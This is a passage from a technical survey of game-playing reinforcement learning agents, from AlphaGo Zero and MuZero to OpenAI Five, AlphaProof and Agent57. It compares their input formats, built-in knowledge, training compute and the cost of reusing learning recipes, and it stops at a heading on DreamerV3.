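Search now supplied the training examples that people had supplied before. Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each. The program then runs 1,600 simulations and visits the first move 1,200 times and the second 400 times, so the search recommends probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Training shifts the network's output towards those figures and its value estimate towards the eventual result of the game. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the error to minimise is

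(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the value estimate, π(a) is the search's probability for move a and p(a) is the network's. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search provides better targets for the network.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that would have to be replaced for AlphaGo Zero to learn a different game. The search uses the exact rules of Go to determine legal moves, the next position and the winner. Games stop after 722 moves if they have not already ended. The input has the shape of a Go board and always shows the position from the point of view of the player to move. The program also uses the board's eight rotations and reflections, and its designers tuned the search settings on Go.

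Removing a feature sometimes left the program with more to learn. AlphaGo received the outcome of ladders as an input, but AlphaGo Zero had to discover ladders itself and learned them only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. AlphaGo Zero still became the stronger player, beating AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same type of network and learning algorithm but kept the handmade features, the rollouts and a start from human games. The rollouts and extra input planes had helped the 2016 program, but a program with a better network and training method could win without them.

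Part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over the version that beat Lee Sedol came from its network design. Silver and colleagues compared four designs trained on the same set of self-play games. The designs used either plain convolutional or residual layers, and either separate or combined networks for policy and value. Residual layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added around 600 more. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Neither change uses knowledge of Go, and residual layers came from image recognition.

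### AlphaZero

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Its designers dropped the assumption that the board is symmetrical. They also dropped the assumption that every game has a winner, since chess and shogi can end in draws. They reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, chess and shogi instead of tuning them again. The input and output formats still had to follow the rules of each game (Silver et al., 2017 preprint).

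| Part of the format | Go | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planes for each position | 2: own stones, opponent's stones | 14: six types of own piece, six of the opponent's, two for repeated positions |
| Positions included | 8 | 8 |
| Additional planes | 1: colour to play | 7: colour, move count, four castling rights, moves without progress |
| Total input | 2 × 8 + 1 = 17 planes of 19×19 | 14 × 8 + 7 = 119 planes of 8×8 |
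| Description of a move | A point on the board, or a pass | A starting square and one of 73 kinds of move |
| Total output | 19 × 19 + 1 = 362 moves | 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 moves |

Of the 73 kinds of chess move, 56 are queen-like moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, eight are knight moves, and nine are promotions of a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. Moving a pawn from e2 to e4 is represented as "start at e2, go two squares forward". Many of the 4,672 combinations of starting square and move type are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how the program also turns the board around when Black is to move, so that the network always receives the position from the mover's side.

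Designing these formats required knowing the rules, but the details may not have mattered much. When Silver and colleagues had the network choose from a plain list of chess or shogi moves instead, it learned a little more slowly but ended up about as strong.

AlphaZero used the same network design between its input and output formats for chess, shogi and Go, although the design suited Go best. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. Convolutional layers assume both properties. Chess has neither, because pawns can move two squares only from their starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. A 3×3 filter passes information only one square further per layer, but seven layers are enough to cross a chess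 board, and AlphaZero has about 40.

With this network, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim about network design, at least for recipe transfer, because a network that suits one game was able to learn a rather different one when retrained. Some other network could still play chess better or learn it faster.

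*Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) reports that better input features helped an AlphaZero-style chess program more than replacing its network with a transformer. The choice of hand-designed encoding can therefore affect how well a general method plays, even if several reasonable encodings work.

A few settings still varied by game. The designers scaled the random noise that makes the agent explore according to the typical number of legal moves, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. They also adjusted the learning-rate schedule, and they stopped overlong chess and shogi games and scored them as draws.

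AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero without using the board's symmetries. Silver and colleagues conclude that a more general method can recover the performance of one that used symmetry to produce eight times as much data. Both programs had trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step and AlphaGo Zero used 2,048. AlphaZero therefore didn't need symmetry to reach that level, but using it might have reduced the training it needed.

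### MuZero

MuZero, the last agent in this line, removed the rules from the search. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain, AlphaZero's search had used the rules in three places: to find the position that follows a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaces them with a model made of three learned functions:

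s₀ = h(observations)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The function h turns what the agent has observed into a hidden state, a large block of numbers. Given a hidden state and a possible action aₖ, g predicts the reward rₖ and the next hidden state. From any hidden state, f predicts move probabilities pₖ and a value vₖ. The search can then explore a sequence of moves by applying g repeatedly, without a simulator.

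Suppose the counter is on square 2 of the five-square corridor from the introduction, and the agent goes right three times. The real rewards are −1, −1 and 9, but an untrained model might predict 0 each time. Training adjusts all three functions together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real ones, the predicted values closer to the returns that followed, and the predicted moves closer to those the search recommended. In its experiments, DeepMind trained the model to predict five moves ahead.

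This process does not require the hidden state to contain the number of the square or to reproduce the observation. If the corridor had wallpaper that changed colour at random, the hidden state could omit the colour, because it would not help to predict rewards, values or moves.

MuZero still gets some help with the rules. The environment lists the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the imagined ones, and reports when the game is over and who won. The search can continue past the end of a game, so the model learns during training that nothing changes after that point. The designers also gave the chess version the last 100 positions instead of 8 so that it could predict draws correctly. They based this number on the rule that a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

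The action encodings also remain specific to each domain. In Go, the model receives a move as one plane that marks the new stone. In chess, it receives eight planes, which give the starting square, the destination, whether that destination is on the board, and any promotion. In Atari, it receives only a code for which of 18 joystick actions the agent took.

The central layers are similar for board games and Atari, but the designers adapted much of what surrounds them. The board-game networks and Atari's dynamics function both use 16 residual blocks with 3×3 filters and 256 planes.

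| Part of the system | Board games | Atari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Piece planes from the last 8 positions, or 100 in chess | The last 32 colour frames, at 96×96 pixels, and the last 32 actions |
| Size of the hidden state's grid | Same as the board | 6×6, after several layers that shrink the picture |
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |
| Target for the value | Final result of the game | Rewards over the next 10 steps, plus an estimate of what follows |
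| Form of the value output | One number | Probabilities for 601 levels |
| Discount | None | 0.997 per step |
| Choice of past positions for training | All equally likely | Positions with large errors more likely |

Several of these differences come from the scoring. A board game ends in a win, draw or loss, while an Atari score can be in the hundreds of thousands. Predicting probabilities for different score levels made learning more stable in Atari. The search formula also needs values between 0 and 1, so the designers rescaled them using the lowest and highest values found in the search so far. If these are 200 and 600, a move worth 500 becomes (500 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 0.75. The same procedure works for any game, without the designers having to supply its maximum score.

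Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and outscored R2D2, the previous leading Atari agent, in 42 of 57 games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and the human reference score is 4,753. MuZero's built-in search was important in Go but nearly redundant in Atari, at least once training was over. The trained agent kept improving at Go as searches became far longer than those used in training, but its improvement in Atari levelled off at around 100 simulations. It played Atari well even when it took its moves directly from the policy network.

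### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

This method is harder to apply to Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which hide part of the map, run in real time and allow an enormous number of actions. The agents that beat professionals at these games used no tree search, and their designers built in more knowledge of the game.

OpenAI Five controls a team of five heroes and learns from game data rather than the picture on the screen. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each hero receives 1,200 categorical values and 14,534 other values, mostly basic properties of 189 units on the map. An action has up to four parts: one of 30 main actions, one of four short delays, one of 189 target units and one of 81 settings that place the action near its target. These allow up to 1,837,080 combinations, although between 8,000 and 80,000 were available to a hero on average. Because the network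 chooses the parts separately, it does not need an output for every combination.

OpenAI simplified the game by limiting the pool of heroes and removing several items that let a player control extra units. Handwritten scripts set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers items. Because a win would come too late and too rarely to guide early learning, the designers also rewarded the agent for such things as gold, experience, kills and destroyed towers. A "team spirit" setting determined how much of a hero's reward the others shared, and the designers increased it during training. Applying the system to another strategy game would require rewriting most of these parts.

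DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) receives a list of units with their properties, a small map and general information such as the player's resources. A transformer processes the list of units, a convolutional network processes the map, and a recurrent network combines their outputs over time. The agent then chooses in steps what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next action. These parts follow the structure of StarCraft, although each type of layer is also common outside games.

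AlphaStar relied heavily on human play. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, and during reinforcement learning it was penalised for straying too far from that behaviour. It also received extra rewards for constructing buildings and units in the same order as human players. Without such guidance, an agent that starts from random actions would rarely discover a sensible strategy for a game that takes thousands of steps. DeepMind trained a separate agent for each of StarCraft's three playable factions, called races. The agents shared a network design, but each learned its own weights, even though they all played the same game.

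### Matrix multiplication, sorting and proofs

DeepMind later applied AlphaZero's method to problems outside ordinary games. In each case, the team turned the problem into a single-player game and changed nearly everything except the central loop, in which a network guides a search and then learns from the results.

AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The school method for two 2×2 matrices needs eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. AlphaTensor starts from a three-dimensional block of numbers representing the whole calculation. Each move chooses three lists of numbers and subtracts their product from the block, which corresponds to one multiplication. When the block contains only zeros, the moves form a valid method. The agent loses a point for each move.

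AlphaTensor's game, in which it looks for ways to multiply matrices, has far too many moves for AlphaZero's output format. Each move consists of three lists of numbers, which for 2×2 matrices contain 12 numbers altogether. If each is a whole number from −2 to 2, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible moves, compared with 362 in Go. For 3×3 matrices, there are about 7 quintillion. AlphaTensor generates a sample of promising moves and searches only among those. The designers replaced the convolutional network with one based on attention. They also trained it on solved examples, which they created by choosing random moves and adding up their products. They used symmetry, which AlphaZero had dropped, to produce different versions of the same problem. In arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, the system found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49.

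AlphaDev (2023) wrote short sorting routines in assembly language, which consists of low-level processor instructions. Each move adds an instruction. A transformer processes the program so far, and a separate part of the network processes the contents of the processor's registers and memory after a test run. The reward combines correctness with speed or length, so the designers added a second value output for speed. They also excluded many pointless moves with rules such as using registers in a fixed order. For sorting three items, AlphaDev found a routine with 17 instructions instead of 18.

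AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Given the text of the statement still to prove, it outputs the next proof step as text. Because a network with random weights could not be expected to find proofs by chance, the designers first trained a transformer on a large collection of code and mathematical text, then on proof steps written by people. Another language model translated about a million problems into around 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practice on.

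AlphaProof's search also needed a new kind of branch. In chess, a player needs only one good move in a position, but a proof step may split a statement into two parts that must both be proved. AlphaProof therefore scored such a step by its harder part. For difficult problems, it also generated variants and trained on them before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest.

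AlphaProof's text format is less restrictive than AlphaZero's planes because Lean can express problems from many areas of mathematics. But the system needs a great deal of human-written text, so some of the knowledge comes from its training data rather than the network's design.

### What the design papers can establish

| System | Input | Action | Search | Human examples | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
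| DQN | Four greyscale frames | Joystick action | None | None | Limited game score |
| AlphaGo | 48 planes of Go features | Point on the board | With the rules and rollouts | 28.4 million positions for the policy network | Win or loss |
| AlphaGo Zero | Stones and colour | Point or pass | With the rules | None | Win or loss |
| AlphaZero | Planes specific to each board game | Moves specific to each game | With the rules | None | Win, draw or loss |
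| MuZero | Board planes, or frames and actions | Board move or joystick action | With a learned model | None | Result or game score |
| OpenAI Five | About 16,000 values per hero | Main action, target, offset and delay | None | None | Result and handmade rewards |
| AlphaStar | Units, map and resources | Action, units, location and delay | None | 971,000 games | Result and human build orders |
| AlphaTensor | Block of numbers | Three lists of numbers | With exact arithmetic | None, but artificial solved examples | Fewest steps |
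| AlphaDev | Program, registers and memory | Assembly instruction | By running the program | None | Correctness and speed or length |
| AlphaProof | Statement in Lean | Proof step | With the Lean checker | Text, code and proofs | Shortest proof |

"No human knowledge" can mean several things, and the differences are missed when systems are compared only by their training data. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five both learned without human games, but OpenAI's designers chose which events in a match earned points, while AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result. AlphaDev had no human sorting programs to imitate, but people chose which instructions it could consider.

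When the designers moved from Go to chess, they changed the formats but kept the network. To move from board games to proofs, they also changed the network and had to find a new source of examples. Adapting the recipe therefore took more human effort as the tasks grew less alike. The papers do not measure that effort, and writing a chess encoder may take much less work than inventing AlphaTensor's game.

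Every system also needed an environment, separate from its network, that could run huge numbers of attempts and score them automatically. MuZero still needed one to play in, even though its designers had replaced the rules inside its search.

Listing a system's built-in parts does not show which ones were necessary. AlphaGo played worse without its rollouts, while AlphaGo Zero used none and became stronger than AlphaGo, but the two systems also differed in network, data and training. The two ways of encoding chess moves suggest that a component can also help an agent learn faster without changing how well it eventually plays.

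Published systems are also the ones that worked, and outsiders cannot check suspicions such as Marcus's about the Atari agent and Go. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero's training worked with many reasonable ways of representing positions and moves, but the only alternative they describe is a plain list of moves. Readers cannot tell how many other games the developers considered or tried before publishing results on chess, shogi and Go. Success in three games the developers chose is weak evidence of how often the method would work in games chosen by others.

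## What the training runs cost and how that limited reuse

The landmark game-playing agents trained for between nine hours and ten months, often on thousands of processors. Their developers measured the training in different units, including games, video frames, processor-days and FLOP, so most comparisons between the runs depend on estimates.

### Reported costs and estimates

| Run | Experience | Hardware and time | Training compute |
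| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | 29 million games | About 40 days | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP (estimate) |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 9 hours | 5 TPU-years (estimate) |
| AlphaZero, Go | 2.9 billion training positions | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 13 days | 41 to 178 TPU-years (estimates) |
| AlphaStar | Up to 200 years of play per agent in an earlier version | 12 agents with 32 TPUs each, 44 days | 0.5 to 2 × 10²³ FLOP (estimate) |
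| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years of play | Up to about 3,000 GPUs and 172,800 CPUs, 180 days of training over 10 months | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP (reported, weight updates only) |
| Agent57 | Up to 90 billion frames per game | – | – |

Only OpenAI Five's compute figure comes from its developer. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports 770 petaflop/s-days, plus or minus 50, up to the match in which the agent beat the world champions. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. This covers only the GPUs that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. The GPUs that chose the agent's actions accounted for another 30%, the CPUs that ran the game for 30%, and overheads for the rest.

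For DeepMind's runs, outsiders have to work backwards from the hardware or the number of games. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which draws on a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, marks whether each figure was reported or estimated. One of Epoch AI's methods uses the type of hardware and the training time. For AlphaStar, if each TPU was a four-chip board with a top speed of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and ran at a third of that speed, the total is

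12 × 32 × 44 × 86,400 × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ × 1/3 ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

If "TPU" meant a single chip, the answer is a quarter of that.

AlphaGo Zero's compute is easier to estimate from its games. 29 million games come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, at about 200 moves per game, 1,600 simulations per move and 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each pass through its largest network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts AlphaZero's Go run at about 41 TPU-years, equivalent to three days on 5,000 TPUs. However, Silver, Hubert and colleagues give a training time of 13 days, which would be 178 TPU-years if all 5,000 TPUs ran throughout. By either figure, AlphaZero used many times more compute to train in Go than in chess.

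One training run can also use more experience than another but less compute. AlphaGo Zero's games contain about 6 billion moves. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times per second of game time, so its 45,000 years of play come to about 11 trillion steps, nearly 2,000 times as many. AlphaGo Zero probably still used more compute, because it searched before every move.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reported that Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 of the 57 Atari games within 5 billion frames per game, or 2.6 years of play at 60 frames per second. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or 41 years. Missing a gate in Skiing adds a time penalty, but the agent gets its reward only at the end of the run, so it is hard to work out which turn was the mistake. Most of the training Agent57 needed to pass the benchmark on all 57 games went into a handful of difficult ones.

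DeepMind and OpenAI did not publish prices for these runs. Multiplying processor-hours by a rental price only roughly estimates what an outsider would pay, and it leaves out failed runs, small experiments and staff. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) argued that AlphaGo's result should be adjusted for hardware, data and effort, since 15 to 20 people had worked on it. He also noted that the largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs to play. This computing power is separate from what training required, and anyone who reuses an agent has to supply it again.

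### Surgery on OpenAI Five

Long training times made OpenAI Five hard to reuse even within Dota 2. During training, its developers kept adding observations, items and actions, and the game's publisher released new versions. Such changes can alter the shape of a network's inputs and outputs, so the old weights no longer fit. Developers usually respond by starting again with random weights, but this was impractical because training took months and OpenAI made a major change about every two weeks.

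OpenAI's engineers instead edited the trained network, a process they called surgery. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a + 3b from two inputs, and the engineers want to add a third input, c, for the time until a useful item appears on the map. They give c a weight of 0, so the unit computes 2a + 3b + 0c and the agent plays exactly as before. Training can then change the new weight if the information helps. To add a unit inside the network, they gave it random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to 0.

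Some changes needed a less exact method. When the engineers expanded the network's recurrent memory from 2,048 units to 4,096, they used random weights small enough not to make the agent noticeably worse. They introduced new actions gradually, by allowing them in a growing share of the training games. They once gave the agent immediate control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. The agent used it worse than the old handwritten script had, and began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone wasted buybacks. The engineers had no exact way to remove an input, so they left obsolete inputs in place and set them to constant values.

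The OpenAI Five team performed more than 20 successful surgeries in ten months. One change moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played the world champions, OG. OpenAI Five won that match 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Those games include 3,140 that the human side abandoned, but the win rate is still 99.0% without them.

After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final code and game version.

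| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute for weight updates | 770 petaflop/s-days at the OG match, 820 at shutdown | 150 petaflop/s-days |
| Result | Beat OG 2–0 and won 99.4% of public games | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and became the stronger player. OpenAI Five's skill had levelled off, perhaps because of what it had learned under earlier versions of the game and network. Its developers had also experimented with its training settings, however, which may have contributed. Surgery avoided retraining from scratch but may have limited how good the agent became.

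Rerun used little compute, but it depended on the longer OpenAI Five run, because the engineers arrived at the final code by experimenting during that run. Restarting after each of 20 changes, with the same compute and time as Rerun, would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days and 40 months. In practice, the engineers would have made fewer changes.

More hardware could have shortened each run, but at a higher total cost. In tests of early training, using eight times as much data per update required eight times as much hardware but made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Reaching the same skill therefore took about 3.2 times as much compute.

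The cost of training also made OpenAI Five's design more specialised. The agent receives data specific to Dota 2 instead of pictures, partly because rendering every frame of every training game would have multiplied the compute many times over. The claims about cost and architecture therefore overlap.

Surgery is good evidence that retraining costs matter, but it allowed only narrow reuse. It depends on most of the old inputs and actions keeping their meaning, which they would after Dota 2 adds an item but not after a move to StarCraft.

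### How training became cheaper

The clearest savings came in Go. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years to train. David Wu's open-source program KataGo surpassed it after training for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same type, or about 1.4 GPU-years. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's training would cost about $1.3 million and KataGo's about $25,000.

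Wu removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in training runs of about two days, and estimated how much longer the program needed to reach the same strength without each one.

| Improvement | Training time without it | Specific to Go? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough searches on some moves, quick ones on the rest | 1.37 times as long | No |
| Forced exploration, removed again from the training targets | 1.25 times | No |
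| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 times | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | No |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times | Yes |
| Extra Go inputs and shortcuts at the end of the game | 1.55 times | Yes |

The first improvement works because a game produces many positions for learning moves but only one result for learning values. KataGo initially searched a quarter of its moves with 600 simulations and the rest with 100, so it finished more games and still had well-searched moves to learn from. Predicting who will own each point helps because the final ownership shows where the program went wrong. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, it can't tell that from the result alone.

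If the effects are independent, the four general improvements make training about 3.6 times faster and the two specific to Go make it 2.6 times faster. Built-in knowledge of Go therefore still saved a lot of training, even though AlphaZero had shown that a program could do without it. Together, the six improvements account for a speedup of about 9 times, out of a total of 50. Wu suspects that longer tests would have shown larger gains, and that differences in infrastructure explain some of the remaining gap.

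KataGo also learned to play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 with one set of weights, because Wu varied the board size and rules during training. Total training compute still grew despite the efficiency gains. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the original run.

Small experiments can help developers predict how much compute larger training runs will need. In his 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, at sizes from 3×3 to 9×9. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, so a 9×9 board would take about 2,400 (7⁴) times as much as a 5×5 board. Jones also found that ten times more training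 could replace about 15 times more search during play. These figures are for Hex, and developers would have to take the same measurements for another game.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57 that passed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games with about one two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 needed. However, it did not match all of Agent57's scores. In Alien, MEME scored about 84,000 after a billion frames. Agent57 had scored 3,100 by that point but reached 253,000 after 90 billion frames.

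Other researchers set a limit of 100,000 steps per game, a little under two hours of play and about as long as the human reference players had practised. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, had a mean human-normalised score of about 1.9 and a median slightly above 1 on 26 games. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues' agent BBF ("bigger, better, faster") reached a similar level without tree search by using a larger network. These results greatly weaken the idea that deep reinforcement learning always needs years of play. But the 26 games came from a list of games that existing methods could already learn, which did not include Montezuma's Revenge.

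An agent that needs many steps to learn can still be cheap to train if its simulator is fast enough. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) presents 12 environments that each run at a million steps per second. The project's next version trains at up to 4 million steps per second on a single desktop graphics card.

Researchers have tested both approaches on Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* describes an agent that obtained 69.7% of the maximum reward after a million steps, compared with 65.0% for people. A much simpler agent obtained about 90% after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes of training. The first approach suits tasks where experience is scarce, such as controlling a physical robot, while the second needs a fast simulator.

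The full version of Craftax is much harder, with 67 achievements and a dungeon. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports an agent that obtained 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps, without human examples. The agent uses the same learning algorithm (PPO) and the same kind of recurrent memory as OpenAI Five, but its network has 14 million weights rather than 159 million. In 1,000 episodes, an untrained network reached only 14 of the achievements by chance, so the agent had to learn the easier ones before it could discover most of the others.

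Cornelisse's run took about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (8 FLOP × 14 million weights × 20 billion steps), assuming roughly 8 FLOP per weight per step to choose actions and learn from them once. Learning from each step several times would raise the total somewhat. OpenAI Five used around 30,000 times as much for weight updates alone. Dota 2 is a far more complicated game, so progress may not explain most of that gap. Still, many more people can now afford to train an agent to play a long and varied game with an old method.

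### When one general run is cheaper

If a general agent has a shared training cost S, and adapting it to each of n tasks costs a, the cost per task is

S / n + a

A developer could instead train a specialist for each task at a cost of c. The general agent is cheaper when

n > S / (c − a)

provided that a is smaller than c. If adapting the general agent costs as much as training a specialist, it never pays off.

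Suppose a general board-game agent took 74 GPU-years to train, as ELF OpenGo did, and another 0.4 GPU-years to adapt to each game. If a specialist for each game also took 74 GPU-years, the general agent would use less total compute for two or more games. If each specialist took 1.4 GPU-years, as KataGo did, the general agent would use less only for more than 74 / (1.4 − 0.4) = 74 games.

| Number of games | General agent, per game | Specialist at ELF's cost | Specialist at KataGo's cost |
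| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.4 GPU-years | 74 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 74 | 1.4 |
| 74 | 1.4 | 74 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 74 | 1.4 |

So cheaper specialists make it easier to reuse a recipe but weaken the financial case for a general agent. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of agent perform equally well. Counting human effort could easily change the answer. Someone has to write a simulator and formats for each new game, so a general agent that saved this work could be worth training for far fewer games.

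For someone who can download a trained general model, reuse is worthwhile if a is smaller than c, because the developer has already paid S. OpenAI Five's surgery similarly let each new version of the agent reuse training that OpenAI had already paid for.

### Returns to reinforcement learning in language models

Developers of language models now follow this pattern on a large scale. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as solving mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute for the original training. This implies that the original training, which other uses could share, took about 2.7 million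 GPU-hours. Developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, so this proportion is now less typical.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying what this extra compute achieves. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the success rate rises. For example, a model with a starting rate of 0.2, a ceiling of 0.6, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1 reaches 0.40 after 2,000 hours. The next 6,000 hours raise its success rate to 0.52, and another 92,000 raise it only to 0.59.

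The curve lets developers compare recipes before paying for a full run. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted performance at 100,000. Some recipes that looked better at first had lower ceilings. Allowing longer answers, for example, slowed early progress but led to better results with enough compute. In one baseline recipe, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but made little difference for the same model once the other improvements were in place.

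These results fit Sutton's argument for methods that benefit from more compute, but with a fixed model, data and recipe, performance eventually nears a ceiling and extra compute adds very little. A larger model, with 16 expert subnetworks, outperformed the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, identifies model size as the most influential of the factors tested. In the cost formula, a higher S can allow a lower a.

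It is less certain whether this makes a model cheaper to adapt to an unfamiliar task. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose, and training on mathematics and code together produced steady gains in both. However, they left tasks with many rounds of interaction, such as games, to future work.

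## Controlled comparisons of learning recipes and networks

The landmark systems differ in many ways at once, whereas controlled comparisons change one thing and hold the rest as constant as possible. Some researchers retrain a single learning recipe on many tasks to measure how well it transfers. Others keep the task and learning algorithm but swap the network to measure how much its architecture matters.

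### Atari as a test of general agents

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) proposed Atari 2600 games as a test of general agents because the games are varied and interesting enough to resemble problems that might arise in practice. Other people also made the games, so researchers could not shape the test to suit their own methods. More than 500 games exist, and the emulator can run them at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times faster than normal play.

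The proposal included a safeguard against tuning a method to the games used to test it. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their agents' settings on five games, then tested them on 50 others picked at random from a list of suitable titles. The agents trained from scratch on each game, so the test measured how well the learning recipe carried over to new games. DISCO, an agent that tried to identify the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the new ones. In Zaxxon, for example, it averaged 70 points, while an agent with the same learning algorithm but a different way of encoding the screen averaged 3,365.

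Later researchers often developed and scored their agents on the same 57 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that evaluation methods had also diverged, which made published scores hard to compare. Many researchers have since adopted its "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a single sequence of moves.

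### One recipe for 57 games

Agent57's main achievement was consistency. The table compares its human-normalised scores with those of MuZero and R2D2, the agent whose design it extended.

| | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games above human level | 57 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean score | 47.7 | 46.2 | 56.6 |
| Median score | 19.3 | 19.4 | 23.8 |
| Mean, counting no game as more than 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
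| Score at the 5th percentile | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

MuZero has the best mean and median but the worst scores in its weakest games. Its score in Beam Rider was 275 times human level, which alone adds 4.8 to its mean, but it did no better than random play in Venture. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prefer the capped mean as a measure of generality because the cap prevents an enormous score in one game from making up for a failure in another.

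Earlier agents failed some games partly because no single discount factor suits them all. With a discount of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004 of its value, so an agent cannot learn from a penalty that arrives at the end of a long ski run. With a discount of 0.9999, the same reward counts for 0.90 of its value. R2D2 passed the human score in Skiing when DeepMind gave it the higher discount, but it became unstable and did worse across the full set of games.

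Agent57 avoids this compromise by learning 32 policies at once, with different discounts and bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations. The developers fixed the range of these options in advance. Before each game, a simple selection algorithm usually picks the policy that has recently scored best, and sometimes tries another. In Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount. In Gravitar, it began with policies that explored and looked only a short way ahead, then moved to ones that collected points over a longer period.

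Agent57 had no games set aside for a final test. For example, one change doubled the number of steps over which training traces errors back through the agent's memory, from 80 to 160, and was studied on ten difficult games from the same 57. Agent57 is therefore good evidence that one recipe can learn every game in this collection, but weaker evidence about how that recipe would do on a new game.

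### How DreamerV3 handles unlike tasks

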